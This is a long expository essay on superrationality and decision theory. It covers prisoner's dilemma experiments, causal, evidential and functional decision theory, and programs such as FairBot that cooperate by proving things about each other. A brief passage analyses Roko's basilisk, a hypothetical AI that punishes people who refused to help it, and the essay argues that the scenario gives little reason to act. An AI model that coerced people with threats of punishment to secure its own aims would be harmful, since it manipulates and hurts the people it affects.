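Some experiments suggest that people reason a little like Hofstadter without having heard of him. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, had people play prisoner's dilemmas in which they sometimes learned the other player's move before making their own. They defected 97% of the time when they knew that the other player had defected and 84% of the time when they knew that the other had cooperated, but only 63% of the time when they didn't know.

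The last figure is odd because most people defect whichever choice the other player made. If they guessed which case they were in and acted accordingly, the rate of defection would be between 84% and 97%. Psychologists call the drop below that range a disjunction effect.

Shafir and Tversky explain this as "quasi-magical thinking". People feel that a like-minded opponent will choose as they do, so they compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection and prefer the former. Once they know the other's move, one of those two outcomes is no longer possible and the reason to cooperate disappears. The same pattern follows from Hofstadter's argument, since your choice can't be evidence about a move you have already seen. Shafir and Tversky interpret behaviour in Newcomb's problem similarly.

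Later experiments found weaker effects. *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects* (Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang, 2006) compares the original results with replications by Croson (1999) and by Li and Taplin (2002), and adds another. The table gives the percentage of choices that were defections.

| | Other known to defect | Other known to cooperate | Other's move unknown |
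|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97 | 84 | 63 |
| Croson | 67 | 32 | 30 |
| Li and Taplin | 83 | 66 | 60 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 91 | 84 | 66 |

Of the four studies, only Croson's had people play against other people, and there the effect nearly vanished. Shafir and Tversky, and Li and Taplin, used computer opponents without telling the participants. Busemeyer and colleagues told their participants that they were playing against a computer. They paid 88 Indiana University students to play, using six payoff tables that each came up once in each condition, and still found a large drop in defection when the computer's move was unknown.

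This is some evidence against the idea that people cooperate because they think the opponent reasons as they do. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that people may think the same of computers, which is possible. The order of play is another problem, because the students always saw each payoff table first with the opponent's move unknown and later with the move revealed. If they learned to defect as they went along, that would explain some of the difference.

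One result is harder to reconcile with quasi-magical thinking. In *Understanding cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Pothos, Perry and colleagues (2011) gave 113 students at Swansea University a long series of payoff tables and asked them to imagine that the money was real. Some students played a prisoner's dilemma. The others played a card game with the same payoffs, in which they chose a red or black card and a second card was drawn from a pack. On average there was no disjunction effect in the strict sense. Students defected most when they knew the other player had defected, and less when they knew the other player had cooperated or didn't know the other move. The card game showed the same pattern. Players can't expect a pack of cards to think as they do, so at least in this experiment something other than similarity explains why people played differently when they didn't know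 the other move. The payoffs were imaginary, though, and people may take another player less seriously when nothing is at stake.

### Perceived similarity

In 2009 the psychologist Ilan Fischer proposed that people use the threshold derived above. In his theory, called subjective expected relative similarity, each player estimates the probability that the other will make the same choice, and cooperates if that estimate is higher than the game's threshold. According to *The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas* (2015), a University of Delaware thesis, the theory predicts more cooperation with similar partners and in games with low thresholds, and an interaction between the two. For example, someone who puts the chance of a match at 70% should cooperate if the threshold is 61% and defect if it is 83%.

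Fischer and a colleague later tested the theory on 504 university students. Two students at a time sat side by side with a small curtain between them and guessed whether each of twelve sequences of symbols came from a tossed coin or from a basketball player's hits and misses. They couldn't see each other's first six guesses, but the experimenter pinned the last six to a board for both to see. They then went to separate cubicles and played a game for money once. Before learning the result, each marked on a line how similar they thought their partner's thinking was to their own.

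The eight games were two prisoner's dilemmas, three versions of chicken, and three of battle of the sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, 73.6% of players cooperated when the threshold was 61%, and 43.5% did when it was 83%. Cooperation fell as the threshold rose in the other games too, for instance from 95.2% to 54.7% in chicken. Players who perceived more similarity also cooperated more. In the prisoner's dilemma, 64.5% of those who marked the upper half of the line cooperated, compared with 46.8% of those who marked the lower half. In chicken the figures were 77.5% and 51.1%.

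Both results fit the theory, but neither is strong evidence that people compare a matching probability with a threshold. The highest and lowest payoffs were 20 and 1 in all eight games, so the two prisoner's dilemmas differed only in the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, which was about 12 in one and about 4 in the other. People may just cooperate more when there is more to gain from it. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had each participant play, once, one of four prisoner's dilemmas that differed only in the payoff from mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as that payoff increased, without any cues about similarity. Participants also expected more cooperation from others when the payoff was higher, which gave them a reason to think cooperating was less risky without treating their own choice as evidence.

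The similarity ratings have problems too. Students gave them after choosing, so those who had just cooperated may have wanted to see their partner as similar to themselves. The ratings are also not probabilities. The median was 6.4 out of 10, and if that meant a 64% chance of a match, it would be far below the 83% threshold at which 43.5% still cooperated. Fischer and his colleague assume only that students who gave higher ratings also thought a match was more likely, and they compared the upper and lower halves of the scale rather than checking each person's rating against the threshold.

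Even if people cooperate with those who seem to think like them, they may be wrong about who does. The number of guesses two students had in common was only moderately correlated with how similar they felt (*r* = 0.37), and students who made the same guesses about coins and basketball could still disagree about whether to defect. On the evidential view, the benefit of cooperating depends on the two players' choices actually matching.

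This matters more when the other mind is unfamiliar. *Identifying optimal decision making strategies and determining effective messaging* applies Fischer's theory to encounters with extraterrestrials and simulates every type of game humans might play with them. The formula is equally valid there, but someone has to estimate *p* with less information than Fischer's students had, since they had seen their partner and six of the partner's guesses.

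### Many weak links

Weak correlations with many players' decisions can add up, even if a weak correlation with any one player's may be worthless. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) uses this to argue that superrationality could matter a great deal in a very large universe. In its version of Hofstadter's trial, twenty people who think alike about strange decision problems each choose between giving $2 to every other participant and keeping $5. Each gets $38 if everybody cooperates and $5 if everybody defects, but a player always gets $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do.

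If each of the other nineteen players is more likely to cooperate when you do, by some amount *d*, then your cooperating goes with an expected gain of 19 × $2 × *d* = $38*d* and costs you $5. You come out ahead on average if *d* is more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a thousand other players, *d* only has to be more than a quarter of a percentage point. With one other player, you lose money even if that player is a perfect copy of you, because you get back at most $2 for your $5.

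Adding players does not by itself lower the threshold. In Hofstadter's own trial it would have stayed at 5/7 with a thousand friends, because each friend added a separate prisoner's dilemma and so increased the temptation to defect. The argument depends on the sacrifice in Oesterheld's game staying at $5 however many people benefit.

Oesterheld thinks we can seldom decide what to do from superrationality alone, because we usually have better evidence about the people around us than our own choices provide. If you know your neighbour's habits, deciding to cooperate will hardly change what you expect from her. We have no such evidence about agents in distant parts of the universe, or in other universes if there are any. If there are enough of them, some surely think about these problems as we do, so our own decisions are among the best evidence we have about theirs.

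His example is a person who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little is left. She can reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1 by her own standards, or do something worth 100 to distant agents who care about other things, such as art or science. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art lives in a world full of interesting things but also of misery, which she could relieve with little loss to her own goals. Neither can affect or contact the other. But if they think alike, one who decides to be generous has reason to expect generosity from the other, and both end up better off. An agent may even have reason to help others who can do nothing for her, because her decision is linked to those of other agents who can.

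The argument requires that a great many agents exist, that they care about what happens in our part of the universe, and that we can guess what they value. Critics of evidential reasoning will reject it outright. The more important problem for the basilisk is that its scenario doesn't involve that many agents.

One human facing one AI has no other links to add to a weak one. A 1% link to that AI is worth acting on only if what the AI might do for the human is worth more than a hundred times what the human gives up. The harms Roko imagined are at least that large, and high stakes make up for a weak link, as they do in Newcomb's problem, but they can't make up for the absence of any link. The human's decision may well be evidence about what many other people in the same position will do, on Earth or elsewhere. That would link humans to one another, but it would not be evidence about whether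 the AI will punish.

The AI can add up small effects across more people, since a single policy could influence everyone who has heard of it. Suppose 10,000 people have, and a policy of punishing makes each of them 0.1 percentage points more likely to help. The AI can then expect ten extra helpers. But it also has to punish everyone who still refuses, which could be nearly all 10,000. The number of punishments therefore grows with the audience, much as the temptation to defect grew with the number of friends in Hofstadter's game.

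## Which kinds of prediction give a reason to act

If two players will almost certainly choose alike, each player's choice is good evidence of the other's. Whether that gives either player a reason to cooperate depends on one's decision theory and, on some theories, on why their choices match.

### Lewis's prisoners

The philosopher David Lewis thought this was the same disagreement as the one about Newcomb's problem. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), he imagines two prisoners in separate rooms, each with a transparent box that holds $1,000. Each prisoner can take the box or leave it, and if one leaves it, the other receives $1,000,000. If both leave their boxes, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both take them, they get $1,000 each. If only one takes the box, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

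Each prisoner faces a choice much like Newcomb's problem. You can take a thousand dollars, and you may also get a million, but nothing you do now affects whether you get the million. The only difference is that the million depends on what your partner does, rather than on what somebody predicted you would do.

Lewis removes this difference step by step. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, because a machine could pay out the million whenever some process gives a result from which someone could have predicted the choice. The obvious process is a simulation, which puts a replica of the chooser in the same situation to see what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It might also be inaccurate, since with these sums the causal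 and evidential theories disagree once the replica predicts the choice slightly better than chance. The easiest inaccurate replica to find is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner.

If Lewis is right, people who take one box because the predictor is reliable hold the same view as people who cooperate because their partner is like them. Lewis rejected that view in both cases, and would take the thousand no matter how alike the prisoners were or how certain they were of deciding alike. His argument also removes a possible worry about the basilisk, since a human who imagines a future AI could serve as a rough replica of it without trying to forecast anything.

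### Signs and effects

Lewis gives the usual causal reason, that taking the box gains you a thousand dollars whatever your partner does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good".

The smoking lesion problem shows why one might want to distinguish the two. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and tends to give them a fatal cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, suppose that 99% of people with the lesion get the cancer and 1% of people without it do. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Giving up smoking can't remove the lesion, so a causal theorist smokes. But smoking is a sign of the lesion, and if smokers' chance of getting the cancer is more than 0.1 percentage points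 higher than non-smokers', a simple evidential calculation favours giving up smoking.

Evidential theorists answer with the tickle defence, which holds that the lesion can affect the choice only through something like a craving. Someone who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more, so an evidential theorist can smoke as well. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the versions of evidential theory that use this defence also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

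The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price defend taking one box because people who do so end up richer on average. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people, and that those who took both boxes never had a million available to them. The statistician Radford Neal, who sides with the causal theorists, notes that the argument from average results would apply just as well to a predictor that was right 51% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks many people would take one box even when the predictor is only modestly reliable. Robert Nozick, who first published the problem in 1969, presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right 60% of the time.

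Intuition favours the evidential side more when the other agent is an exact duplicate. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagines a universe with two matching halves and a double of himself in the other half. If he throws a stone at a bird, his double does the same and a second bird dies. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the second death. He admits that it isn't true causation but considers it just as good for ensuring that something happens. Lewis could accept that the second bird is certain to die and still deny that this is any reason to throw the stone.

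Neal finds one kind of prediction that gives even a causal theorist a reason to take one box. He argues that a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating the chooser's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation would be conscious, you can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation. Suppose you think the two are equally likely, and you want the real person to get the money. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If you are the real person, it loses you $1,000. On average, taking one box gains $499,500 through its effects alone. Someone who cares only about their own future doesn't have this reason, because the simulation presumably ends once it has decided and so can't benefit from the money.

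### The same function in two places

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares wanted a decision theory that lets an agent both take the million in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. In functional decision theory, a successor to the timeless and updateless theories, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, rather than the physical act that would. Levinstein and Soares later defended the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), which gives new counterexamples to both causal and evidential decision theory.

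Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, which resemble Hofstadter's two pupils. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if their designs are quite different. When two systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on it, meaning that both would behave differently if the function had a different output. An agent who faces her psychological twin can therefore ask which decision their shared reasoning should lead to, and she concludes that they should cooperate.

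Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator there shows would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. Correlation alone does not imply dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

On this view, the predictor in Newcomb's problem is like a second calculator, because she has an accurate model of how the agent decides. The lesion is like the matching colour, since it causes cancer without evaluating anyone's decision. Yudkowsky had earlier given a reason to think the two cases differ. If a causal theorist could bind herself before the predictor makes her forecast, she would commit to taking one box, because that would cause the predictor to fill it. She would have no reason to commit to not smoking, because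 that would not affect the lesion.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is that an agent comparing her options has to imagine something logically impossible and work out what would follow. Logic determines what a function outputs for a given input, so if her procedure in fact leads to cooperation, it could no more have led to defection than 6288 + 1048 could have been 7337. Hofstadter's pupils didn't face this problem, because they only had to divide 507 by 13 and never had to ask what would happen if the answer were different.

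### Choosing before the coin lands

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes two insights into decision theory. One is the use of logical counterfactuals, in which the agent imagines its procedure giving a different output. The other is policy selection, in which the agent chooses a rule for everything it might observe instead of a single act. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its situation.

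In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't make you pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether you are lying. Once you are in the city, paying has no good effects and isn't evidence of anything good, so agents following causal or evidential decision theory would keep their money. The driver foresees this and leaves them behind. An agent following functional decision theory would pay, so she gives it a lift.

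To reach this answer, the agent has to set aside its knowledge that it is already in the city. If it holds that fact fixed while imagining that it refuses, refusing saves it $1,000. According to *Operationalizing FDT*, an undated post on the Alignment Forum, an agent imagining a different output must therefore discard the values of everything downstream of the decision, which here includes the rescue.

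Counterfactual mugging is harder to accept, because the person who pays gets nothing in return. Vaniver, commenting on the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), gives an example. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. You win $2 if you call it correctly and owe $1 if you don't. Nobody will force you to pay a loss, but the predictor pays out winnings only if it predicted that you would pay if you lost. You call heads, and the coin lands tails.

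After you lose the toss, paying costs you a dollar and gains you nothing. But people who pay when they lose make 50 cents per bet on average, and people who refuse make nothing. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy that was best before the coin landed. An agent using timeless decision theory in its original form would refuse, because it takes the result of the toss as given. This is the most important difference between Yudkowsky's theory and Dai's. In the following table, the functional agent chooses policies, as Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

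| | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma with an exact twin** | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Newcomb's problem** | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| **Smoking lesion, without the tickle defence** | Smoke | Give up | Smoke |
| **Parfit's hitchhiker, on arrival** | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| **Counterfactual mugging, after losing** | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

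In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) imagines that you can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't one of your options. Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a journal, thinks its recommendations in such cases are insane, but he grants that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

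MacAskill objects with a more drastic case, in which you must choose between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, while Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left because she predicted that you would take Right. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and you will never meet another agent. MacAskill says that on functional decision theory you should take Left despite the bomb, because if your procedure had led to Left, there would almost certainly have been no bomb. He thinks any decision theory must require someone who is certain of each option's outcome to take the best option, and choosing Left breaks this rule.

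The AI researcher Abram Demski replied to MacAskill that one should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem. A gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds wasn't wrong to make it. By that standard, Left is the better policy unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. Another commenter pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, your policy can be to take Left when it is safe and Right when it isn't, and the theories no longer lead to different choices.

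MacAskill also worried that an updateless agent would ignore what it has learned. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then found that she likes hummus better should order hummus. Demski answered that the best policy to choose beforehand is to order whichever she turns out to like. An updateless agent uses evidence, and it acts differently from other agents only when its response in one situation affects what happens to it in another.

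One can deny that such agents do better overall. In Schwarz's Procreation case, you know that having a child would make your life miserable, but you would still rather exist than not, and you believe that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended against having children, you might not exist. It therefore recommends having a child, and you are miserable, while someone who follows causal decision theory stays childless and does better. A commenter objected that the story requires an endless line of ancestors in the same position. Schwarz replied that it only has to be likely that father and child decide alike.

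### Predicting with a crude model

A predictor can be accurate without having anything like a copy of you. MacAskill suggests that Scots might tend to take one box and English people to take both, and that the predictor might go by nationality. Or she might paint the transparent box green, knowing that green is your favourite colour and you find it hard to resist. He thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. Since the predictor doesn't run or represent your algorithm, the natural reading of functional decision theory is that the correlation doesn't count and you should take both boxes, even though the theory's main attraction was supposed to be that it gets the million.

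Several defenders accept this result. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot, a Scot who takes both boxes gets the million and the thousand. Demski was less sure that a Scot's decision would have no link at all to the prediction. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that it influences how they decide. If one of them had decided differently, the others might have too, though they would probably be too few to change the prediction for Scots in general.

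The example is also less favourable to evidential theory than it looks, because an evidential theorist takes into account everything she knows. Neal illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Christopher Viger and his co-authors, in which an oracle called Cassandra predicts the choices of game show contestants. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can tell before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so she should take both on evidential theory too.

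Neal then changes the story so that the contestant has just started her course and doesn't know what other philosophy students do. If she thinks she is typical of them, her own choice is evidence of what they choose. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that 90% of them take one box and that 90% take both, and she knows that Cassandra predicts whatever the majority chooses. If she takes one box, there is a 90% chance that Cassandra expected it, and she can expect $900,000. If she takes both, she can expect $101,000. She should take one box on evidential theory and both on causal theory. She should probably take both on functional theory as well, since Cassandra hasn't modelled her reasoning. Hearing her classmates discuss the problem would remove the evidential reason to take one box.

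A rough model that follows some of the agent's reasoning is harder to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, and compare it to a calculator that a cosmic ray might cause to malfunction. But a calculator that occasionally fails is still adding the two numbers. Someone who rounds them to 6,000 and 1,000 and gets 7,000 is computing a different function that keeps the most important steps. Someone who guesses 7,000 because most answers in that chapter of the textbook are close to it isn't adding at all. All three might come within a few hundred of the right answer. Under functional decision theory, the calculator's answer has the required dependence and the textbook reader's doesn't, but there is no agreed rule for the person who rounds.

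MacAskill objects that the theory will need a sharp boundary somewhere between a lesion and a predictor, and that a tiny physical change across it would reverse the right decision. Several commenters replied that decisions often change abruptly. If one hotel's price rises a cent at a time, at some point you will switch to another. But the hotels are about equally good at that point, so the choice hardly matters. The same is true in Newcomb's problem only if dependence comes in degrees. If it were all or nothing, a microscopic change in the predictor could change the value of taking one box by nearly a million dollars. The commenters' reply therefore requires the theory to treat the person who rounds as a case of partial dependence.

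### Is there a fact about what computes what?

MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and only then. The calculator gives wrong answers if the minus sign means what it does here, but it works exactly like ours if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers. Nothing inside the calculator determines which description is right. A predictor's simulation of you is also a physical process that somebody has to interpret, so the same doubt applies to it.

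One commenter replied that the two calculators match step for step, and that we should use the interpretation relevant to the problem. A simulation that outputs "une boîte" when you take one box counts as agreeing with you, because that output leads the predictor to put in the million. This works when somebody has built a simulation to predict you. It helps less when nobody has, and we are asking whether a person's loose train of thought happens to contain your decision procedure. Demski accepts that the theory needs an account of which computations a physical system performs, and that no satisfactory one exists yet. He adds that anyone who thinks minds are computations needs the same account.

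Schwarz objects that it is unclear how an agent should reason from an impossible supposition. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. If an agent's procedure leads to taking one box, then supposing that it leads to taking both would imply that the opaque box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars, or a round square. Schwarz knows of no good model of such suppositions that avoids this result. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes, which would be false but not impossible.

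Demski answers that causal theorists also assume facts about what would have happened, and that simple versions of functional theory, in which agents reason about what they can prove, work. This is a fair reply to the charge that functional theory makes no sense. But causal claims are easier to check, because one can run an experiment many times with and without the cause.

Claims about what a procedure would have done are often impossible to check. Suppose Alice is deciding whether Bob would cooperate if her own procedure led her to cooperate. She concludes that he wouldn't, and defects. Bob defects too. Even if they can later examine each other's programs, no fact will show Alice what would have followed if her program had chosen to cooperate. Two reasoners could agree about every mathematical result they can test and still disagree about this. They wouldn't disagree about exact copies,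 because the answer there is obvious. But when the resemblance is only partial, each might have picked up different rules of thumb, and no experience would correct them. Very capable reasoners may all end up with much the same rules because those rules are useful in the rest of mathematics, but this isn't guaranteed.

### What each theory asks of a prediction

In Newcomb's problem, the payoffs are a thousand dollars and a million dollars under all these theories. Let *d* be how much higher the probability of a full box is if you take one box than if you take both. You should take one box if *d* is more than 0.1 percentage points, which is equivalent to the 50.05% threshold. The theories differ on what counts toward *d*.

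Suppose a predictor correctly works through the reasoning of one person in ten on paper. She judges the other nine by their nationality and is right about them 90% of the time. You don't know which group you are in or how your compatriots choose. On evidential theory, all of the correlation counts, so *d* is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. On functional theory, only the first group counts, so *d* is 0.1, which is still a hundred times more than you need. On causal theory, *d* is zero because your choice doesn't affect what she wrote. If you learn both that she judged you by nationality and how your compatriots choose, *d* falls to zero on the other two theories as well.

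AI systems also differ about what to include. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports on games in which large language models were given a score for how similar the other player was to them. Another model classified the players' written reasoning. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. Some models, including GPT models, tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom they couldn't influence. Others treated the score as the probability that the players' choices would match and used it to calculate expected payoffs. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what produced a choice, but these results make it unsafe to assume that an AI will follow a logical decision theory just because it is an AI. Designers could also build agents that take the evidential view. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes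 a 2025 framework for agents that treat their own deliberation as evidence about what similar agents will do.

For an updateless agent, the prediction must also respond to what the agent would do in situations that may never arise, because the agent calculates *d* from the standpoint it had before it observed anything. The predictor in the coin bet has to know whether you would pay after losing, even when you win. Alice has to know what Bob would do if he found no money, even though he will never face that decision if she leaves him some.

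## Programs that cooperate by reading or simulating each other

It is hard to establish whether one person's choice depends on another's, but easier with computer programs, because anyone who has a program's code can run it or prove things about it. Since the 1980s, game theorists have used programs to study a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players can predict each other.

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of making a move. Each program receives the other as input and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term in 2004. Binmore had earlier suggested studying players whose code is visible to each other.

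Two programs that always defect form an equilibrium, as in the ordinary game. But both programs also cooperate in some equilibria, and even a causal decision theorist can accept these, because your choice of program affects what the other program reads and so can cause it to cooperate.

### Programs that recognise their copies

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) describes a program called MIRROR that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With Hofstadter's payoffs, a player who faces MIRROR gets 3 by submitting MIRROR and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Two copies of MIRROR are therefore an equilibrium.

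Howard imagines a tournament between five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays every other program once. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, and mutual defection gives each player 1. Each defector gets 9 points from its nine games. Each MIRROR gets 2 points from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

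Howard's program can check whether another program is identical to it without containing a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. The program consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. It checks whether the other program starts with the quoted text and then repeats that text in quotation marks, a test that only an identical program passes.

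MIRROR is too strict to be of much practical use. If somebody adds a few spaces to one copy, the modified version still recognises its own copies, but it and the original defect against each other. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld gives the example of two people who word the same idea differently. One writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Their programs will defect against each other unless the two people agree on the exact text beforehand, which they can't do without communicating.

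Howard suggests that programs could compare only the part of their code that plays the prisoner's dilemma. That part would still have to match exactly, but the rest could differ. A looser test is easier to exploit. Biologists have imagined a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them generous to others with green beards. Howard notes that a mutant with the beard but not the generosity would take advantage of them. Oesterheld recalls that in a real tournament in about 2014, many of the programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code, and he thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

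### Simulation and the regress

A more natural approach is to run the opponent's program and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on forever, so neither reaches a decision.

The regress doesn't arise if only one program simulates the other. Howard imagines a fast program that always has time to work out what a slower opponent will do against it, and then makes the same move. He calls this strategy TAT-FOR-TAT. The slower program in effect faces Newcomb's problem, since the fast program cooperates if and only if it predicts cooperation. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the slower program gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

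The slower program can't simulate the fast one, so Howard supposes that its programmer has a listing of the fast program and includes a copy for comparison. The slower program cooperates with the fast one and with its own copies, and defects against everything else. If several people write such slow programs, those of different types defect against each other but all cooperate with the fast program, which does best. A still faster program could predict the fast one in turn. Howard concludes that any given program could be forecast by some other program, but that no program could forecast them all.

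### How two FairBots prove that they will cooperate

Programs of equal power need a different way to avoid the regress. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so Peano Arithmetic can also express statements about what a program does and what Peano Arithmetic itself can prove.

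Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its axioms don't prove anything false, because it cooperates only when its opponent will. Its behavior against another FairBot is less obvious. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and that all of them gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

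The two FairBots cooperate. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if Peano Arithmetic proves "if *p* is provable, then *p* is true", it also proves *p*. Peano Arithmetic therefore can't prove this conditional for every statement, only for those it can prove anyway.

Let *p* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. Suppose there is a proof of *p*. It also yields a proof that the second FairBot cooperates, and a proof that the first one does.
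2. The first FairBot searches for a proof that the second will cooperate, finds it, and cooperates. The second does the same.
3. So if *p* is provable, both FairBots cooperate, which means that *p* is true. This reasoning relies only on their code, so Peano Arithmetic can carry it out.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic therefore proves *p*.
5. Since the proof exists, each FairBot finds what it was looking for and cooperates.

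The fourth step is the main one. To see why it is valid, consider a sentence *S* that reads "if *S* is provable, then both FairBots cooperate". A sentence can refer to itself in much the same way that MIRROR contains its own description. Now suppose *S* is provable. Then Peano Arithmetic can also prove that *S* is provable, since checking a proof is mechanical. Combining this with *S* gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate, and by the third step they do. So if *S* is provable, both FairBots cooperate. This is what *S* states, so we have proved *S*. *S* is therefore provable, and both FairBots cooperate.

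Neither program has to move first or assume that the other will cooperate. Their code doesn't have to be identical either, since two FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate. Some FairBots that use different axioms also cooperate, as long as both can prove all the theorems of a common system in which the argument works.

The outcome depends on which move the programs try to prove. If two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect, both defect, even though this rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. The proof is the argument from Löb's theorem above, with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP interview, compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, where you want to set up the good one.

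Such a program also loses to FairBot. To cooperate, FairBot would have to prove that the other program's search for a proof will fail. Inconsistent axioms would prove everything, so a proof that some statement is unprovable is also a proof that the axioms are consistent. But Kurt Gödel proved that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. FairBot therefore finds no proof and defects. The other program can't prove that FairBot's search fails either, so it cooperates and gets nothing.

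### A program that doesn't reward blind trust

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, though it could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a fault, and illustrate it with a joke about deciding whether to stay at home with a cold. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, which would give it a small chance of causing a large outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. On paper, this is a prisoner's dilemma with an opponent that always cooperates, but nobody would think they should cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

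Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against programs that cooperate or defect unconditionally. To prove that an opponent would defect against a defector, it needs the extra axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a defector because it can't find a proof that the defector will cooperate, and without the axiom, PrudentBot could not rule out that such a proof exists.

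No program does best against every opponent, because for any program you submit, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except yours. The problem also arises with opponents that aren't designed to single out one program. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly slow-moving versions of FairBot. Any program of the same general kind as FairBot and PrudentBot that defects against unconditional defectors will fail to cooperate with the slower members of the series.

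### Proofs of limited length

As *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, the original FairBot searches through proofs of unlimited length. No real computer could finish this search if no proof existed. Critch therefore considers a version that looks only at proofs of fewer than *k* characters. He proves a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and uses it to show that two such FairBots cooperate if *k* is large enough.

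This works because the length of the required proof grows much more slowly than the limit *k*. The proof has to mention *k*, but writing a number takes only about as many symbols as it has digits, so making *k* a thousand times larger adds only about ten binary digits. Encoding proofs as numbers, so that other proofs can refer to them, adds length, but Critch thinks a well-designed system would keep the increase to at most a constant factor. The proof therefore fits within the limit once *k* is large enough.

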